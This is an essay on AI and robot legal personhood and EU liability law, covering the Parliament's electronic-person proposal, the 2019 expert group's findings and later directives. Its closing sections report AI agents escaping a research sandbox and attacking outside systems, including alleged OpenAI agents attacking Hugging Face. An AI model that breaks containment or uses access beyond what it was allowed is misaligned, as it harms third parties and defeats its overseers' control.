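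He also thinks the analogy with companies is misleading. A legislature could set up a compensation fund for robot accidents without creating a new legal person, but people assume that separate assets require one because companies have both. He adds that a single status would cover surgical robots, military drones and companions for vulnerable people, which cause different kinds of harm and need different rules. In his view, piercing the veil wouldn't solve these problems.

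Fossa asks when a legal fiction is justified. Pragmatists such as Bryson treat a fiction as a tool, justified whenever it serves the law's purposes without unacceptable drawbacks. Fossa doubts that usefulness within the law is enough for robots, because people readily attribute feelings and intentions to machines in a way they don't with companies or ships. If the law calls a robot a person, people may not realize that this is a fiction and may start treating robots as truly responsible.

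Nevejans had a similar concern. She wanted lawmakers to avoid even the terms "smart robot" and "robots' liability". She thought "smart robot" might make people believe that robots think like humans.

Fossa offers no direct evidence that a legal label would have this effect. The American survey by Lima and colleagues shows that people already want to punish machines that no law treats as persons. That supports his view of human psychology, but it also suggests that the law may not make much difference. His argument is a clearer reason to rename the status than to reject it.

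### Liability without personhood

Pagallo, a legal scholar in Turin, thinks both sides confuse being accountable with being a person. He distinguishes legal persons, which have their own rights and duties, from agents that can create rights and obligations, often for someone else, and from things that cause harm for which others must answer. A Roman slave doing business for his master was an agent but not a person. The EU, he notes, operated for almost two decades without legal personality. Conversely, young children are persons, although the law holds them accountable for very little.

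Pagallo's criticism applies to the Parliament, because paragraph 59(f) doesn't make clear whether members wanted full personhood or only some form of accountability. It also applies to Bryson and her co-authors, because robots' inability to answer for the harm they do is a reason to find a way of making someone answer, but doesn't by itself settle whether robots should be persons. Pagallo doesn't think today's robots should have full personhood either. He considers it an empirical question whether they should be accountable agents, and recommends trials like those in Japan's special zones for testing robots, one of which opened in Tsukuba in 2011.

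This argument is persuasive for software that negotiates contracts. But for an accident victim, "accountable" has to mean that somebody pays, and a human or a company would still need to fund Pagallo's registries and insurance policies.

### Delvaux's reply and the Commission's strategy

Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April 2018. According to Hansens, she said that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She complained that the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the preparatory work. At least one of them, Nevejans, had done so. Delvaux said that she herself preferred a risk-based approach, under which the person best placed to prevent a risk is responsible for it.

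Delvaux was right about what the text asked for, but her stated preference is harder to reconcile with her 2016 draft, which made strict liability the rule. She also told Delcker that she wasn't sure the status was a good idea and had mainly wanted to start a public debate.

On 25 April the European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. In the passage on safety and liability, the Commission acknowledged that advanced robots might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they first went into operation. It promised guidance on the Product Liability Directive and a report on gaps in the law, both by mid-2019, with help from an expert group. The passage didn't mention electronic persons, and Pagallo found no mention of them in the press release.

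The European Commission's accompanying staff paper, *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), cites the 2017 resolution only as a call for updated liability rules. It discusses whether the rules on animals might suit robots, since animals are also unpredictable, and whether whoever creates a risk for their own benefit should pay regardless of fault. It also discusses compulsory insurance, as for cars, to protect victims if the liable person is insolvent. This discussion does not mention the possibility that the robot itself might pay.

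The letter may not have influenced the Commission's position on electronic persons. The Commission had been looking into liability for new technologies since 2015, and Carlos Moedas had already left electronic persons out of his speech to the Parliament in February 2017, a year before Nevejans wrote the letter.

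## The liability expert group's answer and the law since

The European Commission invited applications for an expert group on liability and new technologies on 9 March 2018, about a month before the open letter became public, so the group can't have been a response to the letter. The Economic and Social Committee, an EU body that represents employers, unions and other interest groups, had already opposed any legal status for robots in May 2017. According to *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025), the committee saw an unacceptable risk of moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost.

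The half of the group that dealt with AI had sixteen members, most of them legal scholars. One was Ugo Pagallo, who had criticised both sides of the dispute. The Commission asked them whether existing liability law suited AI and robotics, and whether it still encouraged investment and users' trust. They could recommend changes to national and EU law, but only on liability outside contracts, so harm from bad contracts made by robots was largely outside their brief. They met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and published their report that November.

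### Finding 8

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) contains 34 findings. The eighth is that giving autonomous systems a legal personality is "not necessary" as far as liability is concerned. In their explanation, the experts added that there is "currently" no need for it. The finding covers only liability, and the experts took no position on company law, for example on whether an AI could sit on a company's board.

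The experts argued that even when a machine is fully autonomous, the harm generally comes from a risk that an existing person or company took, for example by selling the machine or putting it to work. Whoever took that risk is much easier to find than a human whose action caused the damage, which is who members of the Parliament had looked for and feared they might not find. If existing law doesn't make the risk-taker pay, the experts preferred a new law aimed at people over making the machine a legal person.

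The experts didn't rule out legal personhood for robots. They noted that children have a different legal status from adults and that companies have only a limited set of rights and duties. A robot's status could in theory consist only of duties. This weakens the open letter's argument about human rights, though the experts cited the letter only to show that the proposal was controversial.

But a robot with only duties couldn't pay anyone, so somebody would have to give it money, and that amount would cap liability. Victims with larger losses would bring claims against the people behind the robot, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". If the robot were to earn its own money, lawmakers would also have to settle how it could own property and enter into transactions.

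The cap is a weaker objection than it looks, because the same experts noted that strict liability laws often set one and that a cap can make a new risk easier to insure. Who sets the cap matters more, since a legislature sets the same limit for everyone and can raise it later, while a robot could pay only what its backers gave it, unless the law also required a minimum.

### The car that owes the money

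The experts tested the idea with the example of a fully autonomous car that would be liable instead of its operator. Victims would receive compensation only if someone insured the car or gave it assets. The experts questioned who would do either, writing "(who?)" after each "someone".

If the car has €100,000, like the warehouse robot's fund, and causes the same €330,000 of harm, the victims are left €230,000 short and have a strong reason to sue whoever benefits from the car. If the car has enough money or insurance to pay the full €330,000, the victims receive what the operator's insurer would have paid them, and the car's legal personality is "a mere formality".

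The second half of this dilemma is not quite right, because money that belonged to the car might be protected from the operator's other creditors in a bankruptcy. But insurance can also protect the victim if the operator goes bankrupt. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the experts cited, the insurer itself owes compensation when an insured self-driving car causes an accident. The victim can therefore claim from a solvent insurer without the car having to be a legal person.

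This is the kind of argument Dewey recommended in 1926. The experts accepted that a legislature could create such a person and asked what that would achieve. They didn't invoke fiction theory, but one of them, Maria Lillà Montagnani, later called machine personhood a "legal fiction" in *Liability and Emerging Digital Technologies* (2021), an article written with Mirta Cavallo. She and Cavallo warned that it might create more problems than it solves. Lawmakers would have to decide which machines qualify and how to divide the costs among the people who develop and use them.

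### Is there a liability gap?

The law normally leaves a loss with the victim unless there is a good reason to move it to someone else, so an uncompensated loss is not always a gap in the law. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies therefore relied partly on the comparison that a victim who would be compensated for harm done by a human or an older machine should also be compensated when an AI system does the equivalent thing.

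By that test, the law does have some gaps. A hospital's surgical robot might malfunction in a way that nobody could have foreseen and that has nothing to do with its condition when it left the factory. If the hospital took every precaution, the patient may get no compensation, even though the hospital would have been liable for a similar mistake by a surgeon it employed.

The experts found other gaps in national traffic laws. Strict liability did not cover passengers in Greece or the Netherlands (though Dutch insurers had agreed to pay them anyway), Malta based liability on fault, and Italy's rules applied only if a driver was involved. But in Germany the keeper of a car was already strictly liable, and lawmakers deliberately kept that rule when they adapted the law to automated cars.

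So members of the Parliament were right that some victims might go unpaid, even though the experts found that national laws gave victims "at least basic protection". But in each of these examples, a legislature could require a hospital, a car owner or an insurer to pay, without creating a new legal person to owe the money.

### What the experts proposed instead

The experts thought that no single rule would suit every technology, so they proposed several:

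- The operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from it, would be strictly liable for machines that can cause serious harm in public places. If a factory's transport robot ran into the street and hit a passer-by, she wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the factory had been careless. A self-driving car may have two operators, the owner who chooses the destination and the company that keeps updating the software. The one with more control over the risk would pay.
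- The producer would be strictly liable for defects, including those introduced by later updates under its control. It couldn't escape by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, which lawyers call the development risk defence.
- Anyone who uses a machine in place of a human helper would answer for it as they would for the helper. A surgical robot that made a cut twice as long as a surgeon's would fall short of the standard. Once robots prevent harm better than surgeons do, the standard would come from comparable robots on the market.
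- Producers would have to build in logs where appropriate. If two self-driving cars collided and one owner refused to hand over her car's data, the court would presume that the data supported the case against her until she proved otherwise.
- Victims would normally still have to prove what caused the harm, but courts could lighten that burden if the system was too opaque. If several companies supplied parts of one system and the victim could show only that one of the parts had caused the damage, all of them would be liable.
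- Insurance would be compulsory for some risks, especially where the harm could be severe and the operator probably couldn't pay for it. Where insurance was compulsory, a fund would cover uninsured and unidentified machines, much as the Parliament had suggested in paragraph 59(b).

The care robot that knocks a visitor down the stairs is a harder case, because it works in a private home and its operator probably wouldn't be strictly liable. If a nursing company had sent the robot, the company could be liable for it as it would be for a nurse. If the household had bought it, the visitor would probably have to show that the robot was defective. She would have a good argument, because people expect that a care robot won't learn to knock them over.

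### Bertolini and Episcopo's objections

Bertolini and Episcopo, who had thought a narrow legal status for trading software could have some use, agreed with much of the experts' account of the problems but thought the remedies would often fail victims. They objected to tying strict liability to public places. A smart-home system, they argued, could burn down a house and kill guests who never accepted the risk, yet the experts thought such devices were usually poor candidates for strict liability. The experts also didn't say how severe or frequent the harm had to be to trigger strict liability, so an operator might find out only in court which rule applied.

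They were also sceptical about logs, because a victim would need an engineer to find and interpret the relevant data. A company could hand over all its logs, leave the burden of proof on the victim, and count on the expense to discourage small claims.

Bertolini and Episcopo's most practical complaint is that the proposals add defendants. After a crash, the victim might have claims against the manufacturer, the software provider and the car's owner, and might end up suing the owner, who has the least money. They wanted the law to name one party for each class of machine, who would pay first and then recover money from the others. The experts had suggested something similar for self-driving cars, by making the provider that registers the car liable, but they didn't make it a general rule.

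Bertolini and Episcopo thought the experts had rejected personhood too broadly. For some classes of machine, they could imagine a registered legal person, with minimum capital and possibly insurance, as the single defendant for victims to sue. Those who built and operated the machine could hold shares in the legal person, receive its earnings and bear the cost of its liability in proportion to their shares.

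This design is much better than paragraph 59(f) because it specifies where the money comes from. It also exposes an inconsistency, since the experts denied that one solution could fit every technology but gave the same answer on personhood for all of them. Still, builders and operators could get most of these benefits by setting up an ordinary company to own the machine. The minimum capital also raises the car dilemma again, because it may not cover the damage.

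### What became law

In October 2020 the Parliament itself abandoned the electronic person. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) notes that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. Pizzetti calls the change of position a "volte-face", which is a bit strong, because in 2017 members had asked only for a study.

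Members still accepted much of the old worry, saying in the same paragraph that it could be "very difficult or even impossible" to trace a harmful action to a particular human input or design decision. In 2017 that difficulty had been a reason to consider electronic persons. Members now thought the law could avoid the problem by holding liable everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk.

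Members asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. If there were several operators, each would owe the victim the full amount and could then recover a share from the others. The experts would have made only the operator with more control strictly liable. Members also accepted a cap on compensation after all. The draft law they attached set it at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, and made insurance compulsory.

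In September 2022 the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive instead of that regime. The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims prove fault by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and presume a causal link in some cases, but it would not have introduced strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive.

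The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, did become law. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that they are likely.

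EU lawmakers have therefore adopted only some of the experts' proposals:

| Proposal | EU law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Producers liable for software and later updates | Adopted in the 2024 directive |
| No development risk defence | Rejected, though member states can exclude the defence in some cases |
| Easier proof | Adopted for claims against producers, but not for other claims based on fault |
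| Operators strictly liable | No general rule, so national law decides |
| Liability as for a human helper | No general rule, so national law decides |
| Logs | Part of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers have postponed |
| Compulsory insurance | Only in particular sectors, such as motor vehicles |

### Has the gap closed?

The gap is smaller for people who suffer injury or damage to their private property. The visitor on the stairs will have a better claim against the maker of a robot sold after 9 December. But the maker could still argue, under the development risk defence, that nobody could have discovered what this robot would learn. The visitor's lawyer could reply that everyone knew such robots might learn dangerous habits. How courts treat that reply will largely determine whether the law still leaves a gap in cases like the Parliament's original example.

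The directive still does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The directive makes a company that sells such an agent under its own brand strictly liable for harm to people, but customers who only lose money would have to rely on their contracts or on national law.

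The directive also lets only natural persons claim compensation, so a company can't use it when an AI agent damages its systems. It doesn't help much either when a developer's unreleased model does the damage, because liability depends on someone having put the product on the market.

These limits became a political issue in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover development and testing as well. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also called the AI Act sufficient, as reported by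 Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

That answer is mistaken because preventing harm is different from paying for it. Under the AI Act, regulators can demand information from companies and fine them, but a fine doesn't compensate the victim.

### Personhood outside the EU

In July 2025, a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, reopened the question of whether AI systems might one day need some form of legal personality to fill liability gaps. The Commission described this as a radical option and didn't think current systems were advanced enough to justify it, but thought it worth discussing given the pace of AI development. It also recognised the risk that developers could use the status to avoid liability themselves. The paper did not propose creating AI persons.

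Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, along with personhood for animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather. These laws fit fiction theory well, since a legislature that can create a legal person can also refuse to. But they don't establish who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

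Albania seemed to move toward legal personhood for AI in September 2025, when its government presented an AI system named Diella as a minister. Pizzetti points out that Albanian ministers must be eligible for parliament, which requires citizenship, so one could argue that Diella must be a legal person. But Prime Minister Edi Rama remains formally responsible for whatever Diella does.

### California's suit against OpenAI

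On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models and should have been confined to OpenAI's research environment. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

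The state's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI and call the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument follows the experts' reasoning, because it rests on the company's decision to run the risk and doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have ordered or predicted each step of the attack. The state also alleges a wider pattern, and Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, puts the number of alleged escapes at more than 80.

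Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it isn't an argument for holding the agents liable instead.

The suit is an imperfect test of victims' rights. California is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, seeking civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. Even if the state wins, Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses. Electronic personhood would make that harder if it replaced OpenAI's liability, because Hugging Face would then have to sue hundreds of defendants with no money.
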